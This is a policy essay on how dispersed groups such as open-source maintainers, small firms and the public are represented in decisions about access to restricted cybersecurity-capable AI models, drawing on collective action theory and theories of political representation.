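# Who speaks for scattered and unorganised groups in decisions about access to frontier AI

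## How access to restricted AI models is decided, and whom the decisions affect

Since April 2026, the developers of the most capable AI models have often given new models first to organisations they choose, sometimes under pressure from the US government. The usual reason is computer security, because a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as the people trying to fix them. An *access decision* is a choice about who may use a restricted model, when, and with which safeguards relaxed. These safeguards are mostly filters that block requests resembling preparation for an attack.

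These decisions affect many people who never request access to the model. Much of the world's software contains open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse. Each open-source project depends on a *maintainer*, a person, often unpaid, who looks after it and decides which changes go in. Maintainers, small firms and the general public are each a *dispersed group*, a set of many people or firms that each have a small stake and have no organisation that can act for all of them. A decision-maker who wants to hear from such a group usually turns to an *intermediary*, a body that deals with the decision-maker in the group's name or for its benefit.

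### Anthropic's rules of entry

On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it did not plan to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists the eleven partners that received it at launch. Ten are large companies: Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, and one bank, JPMorganChase. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, is the only non-profit, and it is not clear that it has the standing to represent maintainers. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received the model, but the announcement does not name them.

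By then the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic chose the members. It described them in general terms but published no criteria that an outside organisation could check itself against. An organisation missing from the list had no way to apply, so it had no refusal to contest. Individual maintainers could apply through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source. Everyone else had to lobby for access, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reported in June that organisations had spent two months doing so behind the scenes.

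On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. This time it came closer to stating a criterion. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements before it could start. A project run by a handful of volunteers could easily pass the 100-million test, since many products contain small pieces of open-source code, but it would have more trouble with the security requirements. There was still no open call, and Anthropic described no procedure for disputing its estimates.

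Access widened again on 21 August, on the reasoning that people who receive only a list of suggested repairs have much less room to steer a model towards an attack than people who can type instructions to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could use scans by the successor model, Mythos 5, and promised that security vendors would build the model into their own products. The main condition for this indirect access was being a customer. Open-source projects were to benefit through credits paid to organisations that help them.

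Anthropic introduced a real application process for the Mythos models on 6 October, when it divided its existing Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Its help page, *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), lists who may apply for each. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and a maintainer can apply for it alone, without an employer or a foundation. Red Team Access covers authorised mock attacks, and Specialized Access covers testing systems such as power grids and flight software. Only organisations may apply for these two higher tiers, and Anthropic reviews every application for the highest tier with the US government.

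An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page (2026) also listed grounds for refusal, including a main business outside defensive security, an identity that Anthropic cannot confirm, a legal environment in which the applicant might be compelled to hand over access, and mainly military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic had picked the members of Project Glasswing before there was any application process, and they moved into the highest tier, which is now the hardest to enter, without needing new approval for current models.

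A refused applicant may apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence. Anthropic mentions no appeal. It reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so the company decides both whether a breach occurred and what should follow.

### OpenAI's attempt to avoid choosing

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, started from a different principle. It thought it neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", so it would rely on objective criteria and identity checks, and automate them over time (OpenAI, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026). The same announcement, dated 14 April, said that OpenAI would extend Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme begun in February 2026, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For an individual, the identity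 check meant sending a photograph of a government identity document to a service called Persona, as a developer's note with the same title explained (Willison, 2026).

Applying the same standard to everyone appeals to people who worry about favouritism, because a maintainer in a small town gets the same check as an engineer at a large bank and nobody needs a contact inside the company. But OpenAI never applied this approach to its most permissive models. In April, it offered its most permissive model at the time, GPT-5.4-Cyber, only to security vendors, organisations and researchers that it had vetted. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how the next such model went to defenders of critical infrastructure in May, while "selected maintainers" of critical projects could receive conditional access to a scanning tool. The programme is now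 called Daybreak and has a lower tier, Blue, and a higher one, Red. One factor OpenAI weighs is the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which seems hard to measure objectively.

Automated checks can also go wrong. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company complained of being refused access despite passing the identity check. The researcher said that Anthropic had verified them immediately and that OpenAI had accepted a colleague on the same team. OpenAI's support staff replied that they could neither override nor explain the result, and that the programme allowed no retries or appeals.

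One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the researcher may have been ineligible for some undisclosed reason. The reply is better evidence because it reflected general policy, and OpenAI published the same rule in August. On the same page, the company apologised for a technical fault in verification that had led it to remove access from some individual accounts, and told those people that applying again would not guarantee approval. There is a decent argument for keeping the checks secret, since an impostor would learn from an explanation what to fix, but it doesn't explain why a second person could not review the file.

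By late November OpenAI had relaxed the rule a little. The table compares what the two companies now offer a maintainer who applies alone.

| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment | Any paid plan | An eligible paid plan |
| Proof and security | Government photo ID, sometimes a live selfie; multi-factor login | Identity check; a physical security key |
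| Newest models | Some safeguards relaxed on Claude Mythos 5.2 | Standard safeguards stay on GPT-6.2 Astra; relaxed on the older GPT-6 Sol |
| After a refusal | New application after seven days | Another attempt only if the system offers one; support staff cannot override or explain |

OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra only in the Red tier, which individuals cannot apply for. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions. So although OpenAI objected to deciding centrally who may defend themselves, it currently gives lone maintainers less access than the company that began with a hand-picked list.

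### The US government's part

On 2 June, the day Anthropic expanded Glasswing, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, uses the test to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily provide such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and they may work with the government to select those partners.

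The government therefore gets access before the chosen firms do, and it helps choose them. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to make access to security tools easier for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These operators have no role in the selection, and the order creates no right that a hospital could enforce in court if it were passed over. Under a further clause, the section on model releases cannot be read as authorising mandatory licensing.

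Anthropic had just begun offering the public Fable 5, a version of the Mythos technology with most security work filtered out. Ten days later, on 12 June, the government used a different power. The Commerce Department invoked national security export controls to bar the company from giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, Kahn (2026) reported for Fortune. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night.

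According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards, but said the technique had revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company did not dispute that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

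Access was restored through negotiation. According to the German broadcaster DW, authorities first let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, then lifted the controls after Anthropic made commitments that included detecting and addressing security risks. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

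Meanwhile, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview on 26 June. The company said the government had asked for the limited release and knew which partners were taking part. Participants had to be organisations with an OpenAI account representative, which excludes nearly every volunteer and most small firms regardless of merit. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, citing The Information, reported that the administration was approving customers case by case and that its criteria were unclear. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. OpenAI still objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

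Critics on both the left and the right dispute the word "voluntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the action against Anthropic worked as a threat to every other developer. It notes that OpenAI waited for the government's go-ahead, which came on 8 July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also calls the order a de facto preapproval regime. Two episodes that each ended within three weeks are thin evidence for that label, but OpenAI's decision to wait is what one would expect if the threat were real.

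The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could count one political party as a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other without the public knowing. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened. Without published criteria, an excluded organisation cannot tell whether officials assessed it against any.

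### What the affected groups stand to gain or lose

Access to a restricted model lets maintainers search their project's code for flaws before an attacker does. Other people's access matters to them just as much. Glasswing partners scan open-source code as well as their own, and by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Someone has to check each report, write a fix and get it to users, and Anthropic described verifying, disclosing and patching as the new bottleneck. Each organisation that joins can add to the workload of a volunteer who had no say in admitting it and who may be unable to run the model that wrote the report.

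The work often happens under an *embargo*, a period when only a chosen few know of a flaw, so that they can fix it before it becomes public. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of many unrepaired flaws. These are short codes that will let it prove later what it knew without revealing the flaws now. Attackers can't learn about the flaws from the hashes, but neither can the software's users, who remain exposed and can't take precautions of their own.

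Small firms also have a commercial stake. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the largest sellers of security products, were launch partners and could work with Mythos Preview months before a smaller competitor could apply for anything comparable. Axios described access to models as a new source of competitive advantage in the industry. The October rules make access easier for small firms than it was before. A testing company without the usual accreditations can qualify for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs at least two certified testers and supplies some evidence of recent work, but it needs a second approval before it uses the model for clients. Small firms outside the security business, such as dentists' offices, are affected mainly by whether their suppliers have access and what they charge for the result.

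The public mostly gains or loses without noticing. If a hospital's software is repaired in time, patients notice nothing. Wider access lets more defenders use the model, but it also raises the chance that a thief or a hostile state obtains it through one of them. Tighter access lowers that risk but leaves more software unexamined. Delay is also risky, because Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have models of similar strength within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need advanced tools, at a time when roughly 200 organisations had been offered Mythos. A member of the public could reasonably want wider or narrower access, so decision-makers cannot assume what the public wants.

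### Receiving access and having a say

People can have access to a model without having a say in who else may use it and on what terms. The maintainer with Defense Access, for example, can use the model but has no such say, as far as the published rules go. Federal officials have both, since they may receive models early and help select the partners who get access after them. A patients' association could in principle have a say in which hospital suppliers should get access first without ever using the model itself. Giving more people access is welcome to those people, but it does not change who makes the decisions.

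Being consulted is somewhere in between. Anthropic wrote that its June expansion followed weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. In that announcement, it did not name the maintainers or say how it found them or whether they changed anything. The government's influence is easier to trace, because the October rules give it a part in reviewing every application for the top tier.

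If an intermediary spoke for maintainers in such talks, one would want to know its *mandate* (the authority maintainers have given it, and the limits of that authority) and its *accountability* (its duty to explain its actions to them, and their power to correct, replace or leave it). An intermediary that depends on a developer's goodwill is open to *capture*, in which its decisions steadily shift towards the interests of those it should check or balance. A *multistakeholder body*, in which companies, civil society, technical experts and often governments share in decisions, would face the same risk. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organisation joining the private and public sectors could eventually take on this kind of security work.

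The *representation gap* is the difference between those a decision affects and those whose interests carry weight in it. People can lack a representative and still have their interests weighed, so the gap is not the same as the number of people without one. Anthropic's 100-million test gave weight to the interests of ordinary people who had no representative, and it probably served many of them well. But Anthropic chose the test, made the estimates, and could drop both at any time without asking any of those people.

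## Why large, scattered groups rarely organise

Maintainers, small firms and members of the public might have more say in access decisions if they organised and chose people to speak for them. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that large groups usually don't organise, even if every member agrees about the goal and would gain from reaching it. Scholars had long assumed that a group with a common interest would organise once enough was at stake.

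### Olson's argument

Most lobbying aims at something the whole group will share, such as a favourable rule. Nobody can feasibly keep the benefit from a firm that did nothing to win the rule, so each firm would prefer that the others pay for the campaign. Economists call taking the benefit without paying *free riding*.

Whether anyone pays for a campaign depends on the size of each member's share of the benefit. Let V be the rule's value to the whole group, F the fraction one member receives, and C the cost of the campaign. A member who pays for the campaign alone gains only if F × V is greater than C.

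Suppose a rule is worth $2 million to an industry, twenty times the $100,000 cost of campaigning for it. If the industry consists of five firms of equal size, each would gain $400,000, and any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and still be $300,000 better off. If it consists of 10,000 such firms, each would gain only $200, and none of them will spend $100,000 to get it.

The small firms could split the campaign's cost at $10 each. But one firm's $10 is only a ten-thousandth of the total and almost certainly won't decide whether the campaign succeeds. If enough others pay, the firm gets its $200 anyway, and if they don't, it has wasted its $10. It does better to keep the money either way, and the other 9,999 firms can reason the same way. A smaller club wouldn't solve this, because it would need more than 500 firms before the members' gains exceeded their costs, and each of those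 firms would do better among the thousands outside. Someone would also have to find the 500, explain the rule to them and collect the money, which costs more as numbers grow. Five firms can agree in a single meeting, and they will notice if one of them doesn't pay.

Even a sensible owner who knows that everyone loses if everyone holds back may not contribute. Olson compared this with a market of many small producers. All of them would earn more if all produced less, yet no producer cuts its own output, because the price would fall just the same. He also noted that states can call on patriotism, a shared culture and everyone's need for law and order, yet no major modern state has managed to replace taxes with voluntary contributions. Olson accepted that people will do small things for a cause, such as voting, because they hardly notice the effort. So a petition from thousands of maintainers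 is quite possible, but paying someone to sit through months of talks with a developer is much harder.

Small groups also spend less than would be best for them. If another $300,000 would make the rule worth a further $1 million, the five firms would together gain $700,000, but each firm's share of the extra value is only $200,000, so none will pay for it alone. Differences in size also matter. If one giant among the thousands of small firms receives a tenth of the original $2 million, its share is $200,000, so it will pay for the campaign by itself. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small, because the small firms get the rule for nothing. But the giant also decides what to ask for, and it will probably choose the version of the rule that suits it best.

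### How some large groups organise anyway

Large groups can act if they reward people who contribute or punish people who don't. Olson called these rewards and punishments *selective incentives*. American unions grew once they could get employers to hire only union members, and many states required every practising lawyer to join the state bar association. The American Medical Association relied more on rewards. It helped doctors defend themselves against malpractice suits, and it published a journal that 89 percent of doctors in one Michigan survey received. Its political power was a by-product of these services. University teachers got their journals and conferences from separate learned societies, which Olson thought was the main reason their political association never became as powerful.

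Governments can also supply the incentive. After 1914 the US government helped pay for advisers who taught farmers better methods, and many states funded a county's adviser only if its farmers formed an association. Advisers gave members priority. These associations combined into the American Farm Bureau Federation, which became the country's largest farm organisation.

A large membership is therefore weak evidence of a mandate. A doctor who joined for help with malpractice suits has reason to stay even if he dislikes the lobbying, and Olson suggested that this is why many lobbies take positions that their own members must find disagreeable. A broad membership also does not mean that many people share control. The National Association of Manufacturers had a few thousand members when Olson wrote, but about 5 percent contributed half the money, and fewer than 1 percent had held 63 percent of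 all directorships.

### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few or are spread over many. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he thought economists' theories of capture were misguided, so in the late 1970s he sent students to see how agencies set standards and handled conflicts. The American examples below come from a Stanford GSB teaching handout, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), and the AI access examples are invented.

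| Who gains and who pays | Wilson's term | American example | Possible example in AI access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Few gain, few pay | Interest-group politics | Telecommunications | Rival security vendors compete for early access |
| Few gain, many pay | Client politics | Rivers and harbours | Chosen partners get a model, and their reports add to maintainers' work |
| Many gain, few pay | Entrepreneurial politics | Closing loopholes | Partners must supply a tested fix with every flaw they report |
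| Many gain, many pay | Majoritarian politics | Welfare increases | A developer delays a model for everyone while maintainers repair common software |

Scattered groups do worst in client politics, because the few who gain have a strong reason to lobby and the many who lose may not notice their loss. They have a better chance in entrepreneurial politics, but someone has to take up their cause, such as a politician who wants votes, a campaigner who believes in it or, in some countries, a publicly funded advocate. The political scientist Melnick gives the example of clean air. Each person who breathes it gains a little, while the costs fall on a fairly small number of companies, so Olson's logic implies that lawmakers will neglect the public's interest. Congress nevertheless passed a strict Clean Air Act in 1970, championed by Senator Edmund Muskie.

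### Evidence from American lobbying

Organisations in Washington mostly represent narrow interests with a lot at stake, as Olson's theory predicts. In *Louder Chorus — Same Accent*, Schlozman and colleagues counted the organisations active in Washington politics from 1991 to 2011. The number more than doubled, but business interests were a majority in every year. Organisations for the less privileged never exceeded 3 percent, and public interest and identity groups together never reached 10 percent. Corporations were by far the most common type of economic organisation, which fits the theory because a company that lobbies for itself has no free riders.

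Yackee and Yackee (2006) came closer to measuring influence than a count of organisations does. They studied US rulemaking, in which agencies publish draft rules and anyone may comment, and analysed almost 1,700 comments on over 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and that influence grew as businesses' share of the comments rose.

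Officials may have favoured business, or business may have sent more useful comments. Other research suggests that the second explanation is at least partly right. Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters studied ninety proceedings on toxic substances at the US Environmental Protection Agency. According to The Regulatory Review's *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, regulated firms sent the vast majority of the detailed comments, which the agency had to answer to satisfy the courts. The firms also dominated informal meetings with officials. Carpenter and colleagues (2022) collected over 260,000 comments on rules implementing the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, and found that wealthier organisations were more likely to take part. Anyone may comment for free, but writing a comment that an agency has to take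 seriously requires experts and lawyers. Technical standards bodies are also open to anyone, but participants must be able to afford the meetings.

*Does Money Buy Power* (2007) provides evidence on the other side. It examined 98 randomly selected policy issues, using more than 300 interviews and information on more than 1,200 organised interests. Businesses and occupational groups had far more money overall, but the two sides of any given issue tended to have similar resources. A poor group may therefore be on the same side as a rich one. But a group that never organised isn't on either side, so the comparison leaves out the people Olson was most worried about.

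Policy historians also credit advocacy groups that claim to represent the public more often than Olson would lead one to expect. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) reported that these groups are often the ones to which historians attribute significant policy changes, although business groups are much more numerous. This finding is evidence against the view that scattered interests always lose, but it is weaker evidence against Olson's claim about organising, because a few committed people can run an advocacy group while most of the public contributes nothing.

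### When shared interests prevail

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that free riding is not inevitable. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described communities that had looked after shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for generations, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a family could send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. The communities that lasted had clear membership, let members help write the rules, watched for cheating, and started with small penalties that rose for repeat offenders.

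The herders Ostrom studied could see their neighbours' cows, but ten thousand firms in different cities can't watch each other so easily, and most of them have never met. Her work is therefore better evidence about a single open-source project than about maintainers as a whole. But she also found small groups that had combined, layer by layer, into larger organisations, which suggests that maintainers needn't all join one association to act together.

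In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), the political economist Gunnar Trumbull argued that the main difficulty for scattered interests is persuading policymakers that their aims are legitimate, and that organising matters less. An industry that lobbies for itself invites suspicion. Consumers can win by forming "legitimacy coalitions" with activists, regulators and sympathetic companies, united by a convincing account of how their aim serves the public. Trumbull's examples include drug policy in the United States and farm policy in Europe, where industry had less power than people commonly think.

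Research on rulemaking gives this some support. In an interview on Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar reported that agencies change rules in response to comments, especially those from coalitions of different kinds of organisation. But a scattered group needs its allies more than they need it. If a sympathetic company's interests change, the group may lose the company's money and its access to officials.

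### Maintainers' time

Lobbying mainly takes time, and many maintainers already work for free. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid people to maintain open-source projects, about 60 percent of maintainers were unpaid. Many widely used packages have only one maintainer, with no colleague to review code while they attend a meeting.

AI has made the shortage worse. OpenSSL, whose software encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to receive about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was receiving roughly 70, as Poireault (2026) reported in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. In May the founder of Linux, Linus Torvalds, said that the private security mailing list for the operating system's core, or kernel, had become "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same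 flaws.

Better models have not solved the problem of maintainers' workload, because a correct report takes more work than one they can throw away. The curl project, which makes a data-transfer tool, stopped paying for reports of flaws in January after receiving many poor AI-generated ones. By April its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said that the poor reports had stopped and that good ones were still increasing. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says the wider shift began in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched their restricted programmes. If he is right, access decisions are a direct cause of maintainers' extra work.

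Proposed code changes add to the queue of work for open-source maintainers. The Linux Foundation surveyed 234 contributors and maintainers, who estimated that about one in four proposed changes was low-quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers of those projects now worry most about burnout. The question combined low-quality code with AI-generated code, some of which is good, so the figures don't show how much of this work was wasted.

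Olson's argument applies to time as well as money. Suppose that if someone spent 400 hours negotiating, developers would agree to make their partners remove duplicate reports and attach a tested fix to each remaining report. The rule would save 10,000 maintainers 50 hours each per year, or 500,000 hours in total. No maintainer would spend 400 hours to save 50 in the first year, and those with the most reports to handle would gain the most but have the least time to negotiate.

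Maintainers can do some things alone. Stenberg didn't need anyone's agreement to stop paying for reports, and about one project in ten bans AI-assisted contributions. Ostrom admired this kind of self-government, but a project's rules don't bind an AI developer choosing who gets its next model.

Maintainers would probably need allies for that, and many companies have good reason to help. A Harvard Business School paper estimates that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source didn't exist, as Zorz (2026) notes in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Between May and July 2026, IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, the security firm Chainguard, NVIDIA, the Linux Foundation and a Linux Foundation forum for the financial sector launched five separate efforts to speed up repairs to open-source software. Olson would have expected the organisations with money and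 a large stake to move first. Their aims only partly overlap with those of maintainers. A Red Hat engineer said the mission of its Lightwell project was to meet the needs of the company's enterprise customers, so Red Hat has less reason to help a volunteer whose code those customers don't use.

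## What entitles one body to speak for others

A company such as Red Hat can help maintainers without claiming to speak for them. An intermediary that negotiates in their name has more power over them, because an AI developer that has heard from it may see no need to hear from anyone else. Political theorists first worked out what could justify such a position for elected politicians, and have since applied the same ideas to charities, campaigners and other unelected bodies.

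### Authority and conduct

The usual starting point is Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains, separates the different things people mean when they call someone a representative. Authorisation is the process by which a representative obtains the position, such as an election or an appointment. Accountability, in her sense, means that the represented can punish a representative who ignores their wishes. A body can have both and still do the job badly. For example, maintainers might elect a board every year and be able to vote it out, yet the board might never read a message from them. Pitkin therefore focused on the representative's conduct and defined representing people as acting in their interest "in a manner responsive to them".

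Interest and responsiveness can conflict. Suppose most maintainers want access to a new model at once, but their representative has seen confidential evidence that an early release would bring them more reports than they could handle. A *delegate*, who follows the instructions of the represented, would ask for access, while a *trustee*, who relies on independent judgment, would ask for a delay. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a member of parliament who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. Pitkin thought both sides were partly right. She held that a representative need not obey every wish of the represented, but that their wishes must be "potentially there and potentially relevant", and that there should be no serious, lasting conflict between those wishes and what the representative does. By that standard,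 a trustee who asks for a delay can still represent maintainers if they wouldn't object once they knew the reason.

Some people care more about whether a representative resembles the people represented, which is called *descriptive representation*. Citizen panels rely on it. A maintainer on a committee knows what a flood of security reports is like, and other maintainers may trust her more because of it. Pitkin objected that resemblance leaves no room for accountability. The philosopher Iris Marion Young added that one member of a group can't represent the group's full variety. A Latino representative, for example, might speak for straight Latinos and overlook gay ones. Similarly, a maintainer paid by a company may not notice what matters to someone who looks after a small package at weekends.

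Holding a representative to account also takes time, which maintainers don't have. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes a less demanding arrangement, in which people choose someone who already shares their aims, rely mostly on that person to explain decisions, and use punishment only as a fallback. This would suit maintainers well if they chose the representative themselves. If a developer or donor chooses, it will look for someone whose aims match its own.

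### Claims, audiences and the people claimed

Pitkin treated the represented as a group that already exists, with interests that a representative can discover. Michael Saward (2006) argued in *The Representative Claim* that representatives partly create the group they speak for by describing it in a particular way. In his account, someone claims to an audience that a would-be representative stands for a certain picture of some people.

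A foundation's publicity staff might tell an AI developer that the foundation speaks for overworked volunteer maintainers who need free scanning tools. This picture is selective, because some of the maintainers would prefer fewer reports to more tools. They can dispute the claim, which Saward calls "reading back", by asking "who are you to tell me what I want?" But they may never hear of the claim, or they may lack the foundation's access to the developer. The claim then silences them, because the developer believes it has already heard their view.

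Elections at least give a visible verdict on claims about what the public thinks. Before the British election of 2005, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed the public as deeply concerned about immigration, and Saward notes that the vote did not support this claim. Maintainers hold no such vote, so if 10,000 of them don't object to what a foundation says about them, they may agree with it or they may be too busy to object.

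Saward first set out to explain how representation works, without judging when it is legitimate. He later proposed that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy if the appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions (Saward, conference abstract in *Making Representations*). Theorists can't decide this for the constituency, and presumably developers can't either, so an invitation to a developer's meeting is weak evidence that a body represents anyone. In an essay for openDemocracy, Saward suggested asking whether the people concerned have a chance to make counter-claims, and listening for people we wouldn't hear from unprompted.

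Critics reply that acceptance proves little if the representative shaped what people want. If the foundation spends a year telling maintainers that they need scanning tools, it has partly produced their agreement. The political theorist Lisa Disch answers that one can still examine the conditions in which people formed their views, including who could make claims and who could respond. This seems fair, but it makes the standard harder to apply. A survey showing support for the foundation would not be enough if maintainers had heard only the foundation's side.

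The audience has duties too. The philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that people can become representatives simply because an audience treats them as such. Daniel Stenberg speaks for curl, but if officials began to treat his public remarks as the view of maintainers in general, he would become the maintainers' informal representative, even if he didn't know or didn't want the role. Under Salkin's test, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an audience may treat a person or body as a representative only if it has concluded that they probably know enough to speak for the group, are willing to, and have or would have the group's authorisation. It must also have answered any standing objection to treating them that way. Salkin concedes that these conditions are hard to meet. Still, in an access decision they rightly put the burden on the developer, which has more time and money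 to check an intermediary's standing than maintainers have to challenge it.

### Representatives who appoint themselves

In 2000, after protesters had shut down global trade talks in Seattle, The Economist asked who had elected the charity Oxfam. It doubted that the groups claiming to act for the world's poor answered to anyone. Yet the World Bank had included Oxfam in its discussions of debt relief as a representative of the poor. In *Who Elected Oxfam?*, the political theorist Laura Montanaro asked how such a body could be legitimate without an election.

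She distinguishes the *claimed constituency*, the people a body says it represents, from the *authorising constituency*, the people who can approve of what it does and demand an explanation. The musician Bono, for instance, claims to speak for Africans who suffer from poverty and disease. He seeks approval from the more than seven million members of ONE, the organisation he helped to found. If few of those members come from the people he claims to speak for, one can reasonably worry that the relationship is paternalistic. The same worry would apply to an association that claims to represent small firms but has to satisfy a few large security vendors.

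Montanaro does not conclude that such bodies should stop speaking for others. Elections have serious faults of their own. A voter has one vote to express views on dozens of policies, and debt or pollution in one country can harm people who vote in another. Self-appointed representatives can draw attention to people whom formal politics overlooks. They can also make matters worse by speaking for groups that already have plenty of influence, or by following their donors when the donors and the people they represent want different things.

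Montanaro would look at both whether the claimed constituency authorises the body and what the body's work does for that constituency and for others. She accepts that people can benefit from a representative they did not, and perhaps could not, authorise. Bono, for example, may have helped persuade the G8 governments to double their funding for African countries. In her view the benefit is real, but it isn't achieved in a recognisably democratic way, and the effects need extra scrutiny.

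### Legitimacy from participation, procedure and results

Political scientists who study the European Union have faced a related problem, because its institutions make important decisions at some distance from voters. Fritz Scharpf's *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998) distinguished two ways to justify the power to make decisions that bind everyone. *Input legitimacy* comes from participation, and requires that decisions express what the people concerned want. *Output legitimacy* comes from results, and requires that decisions serve those people's common interest by solving problems they can't solve individually, through markets or through voluntary cooperation.

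Vivien Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added *throughput legitimacy*, which depends on the process between people's demands and the final decision. That process should be efficient, transparent and open to the groups concerned, and someone should answer for the outcome.

All this theory is about governments, which can force people to obey. An AI developer can't do that to maintainers, but it can refuse them access and create work they didn't ask for, so it owes them a similar justification. Anthropic's 100-million test is an argument from results and OpenAI's uniform identity checks are an argument from procedure, but neither company has given maintainers a vote.

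These sources of legitimacy can conflict. Unanimous consent is the purest form of participation, since someone who agreed to a decision has little ground for complaint. But Scharpf notes that seeking consensus can prevent any effective solution when people want different things. If every affected project had to approve the date for disclosing a flaw, attackers might find the flaw first. Majority voting is quicker, but Scharpf argues that participation justifies it only if the majority cares to some extent about the minority's welfare. This requires a sense of belonging together, which is plausible within one open-source project but much less so among volunteers, dentists and hospital patients.

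Procedure also has a more limited role than participation or results. Schmidt (2019), in *Is there a deficit of throughput legitimacy in the EU?*, argued that good results can make up for weak participation, and vice versa, but even the best procedure can't make up for a lack of either. But bad procedure can discredit both. In 1999 the European Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned over charges of nepotism and abusive contracting, and the scandal obscured its notable achievements. Even the qualities of a good procedure can conflict. Transparency can make decisions slower or less effective, which is why security teams use embargoes. In the earlier paper, Schmidt was more hopeful that participation, results and procedure can strengthen one another. For example, a developer that asked maintainers which reports waste their time would increase participation and probably get better results.

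A decision can also be legitimate in one country but not in another that it affects. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could be legitimate in Germany while raising unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. The US government's June order against Anthropic is similar, because the officials responsible ultimately answer to American voters, but the order barred every foreign national from two models.

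### A competent body that nobody can correct

In a later German essay, Scharpf said he would now give results priority over participation, because solving shared problems is the basic reason for having government. One might go further and say that only results matter, so an intermediary that serves people well is entitled to speak for them, however it got the job.

Suppose four large software companies pay for a foundation that negotiates with AI developers on behalf of maintainers. Its staff are able and honest. Within a year they persuade developers to attach a tested fix to every report, and the time a typical maintainer spends on reports falls from ten hours a week to four. Maintainers didn't choose the staff and can't replace them.

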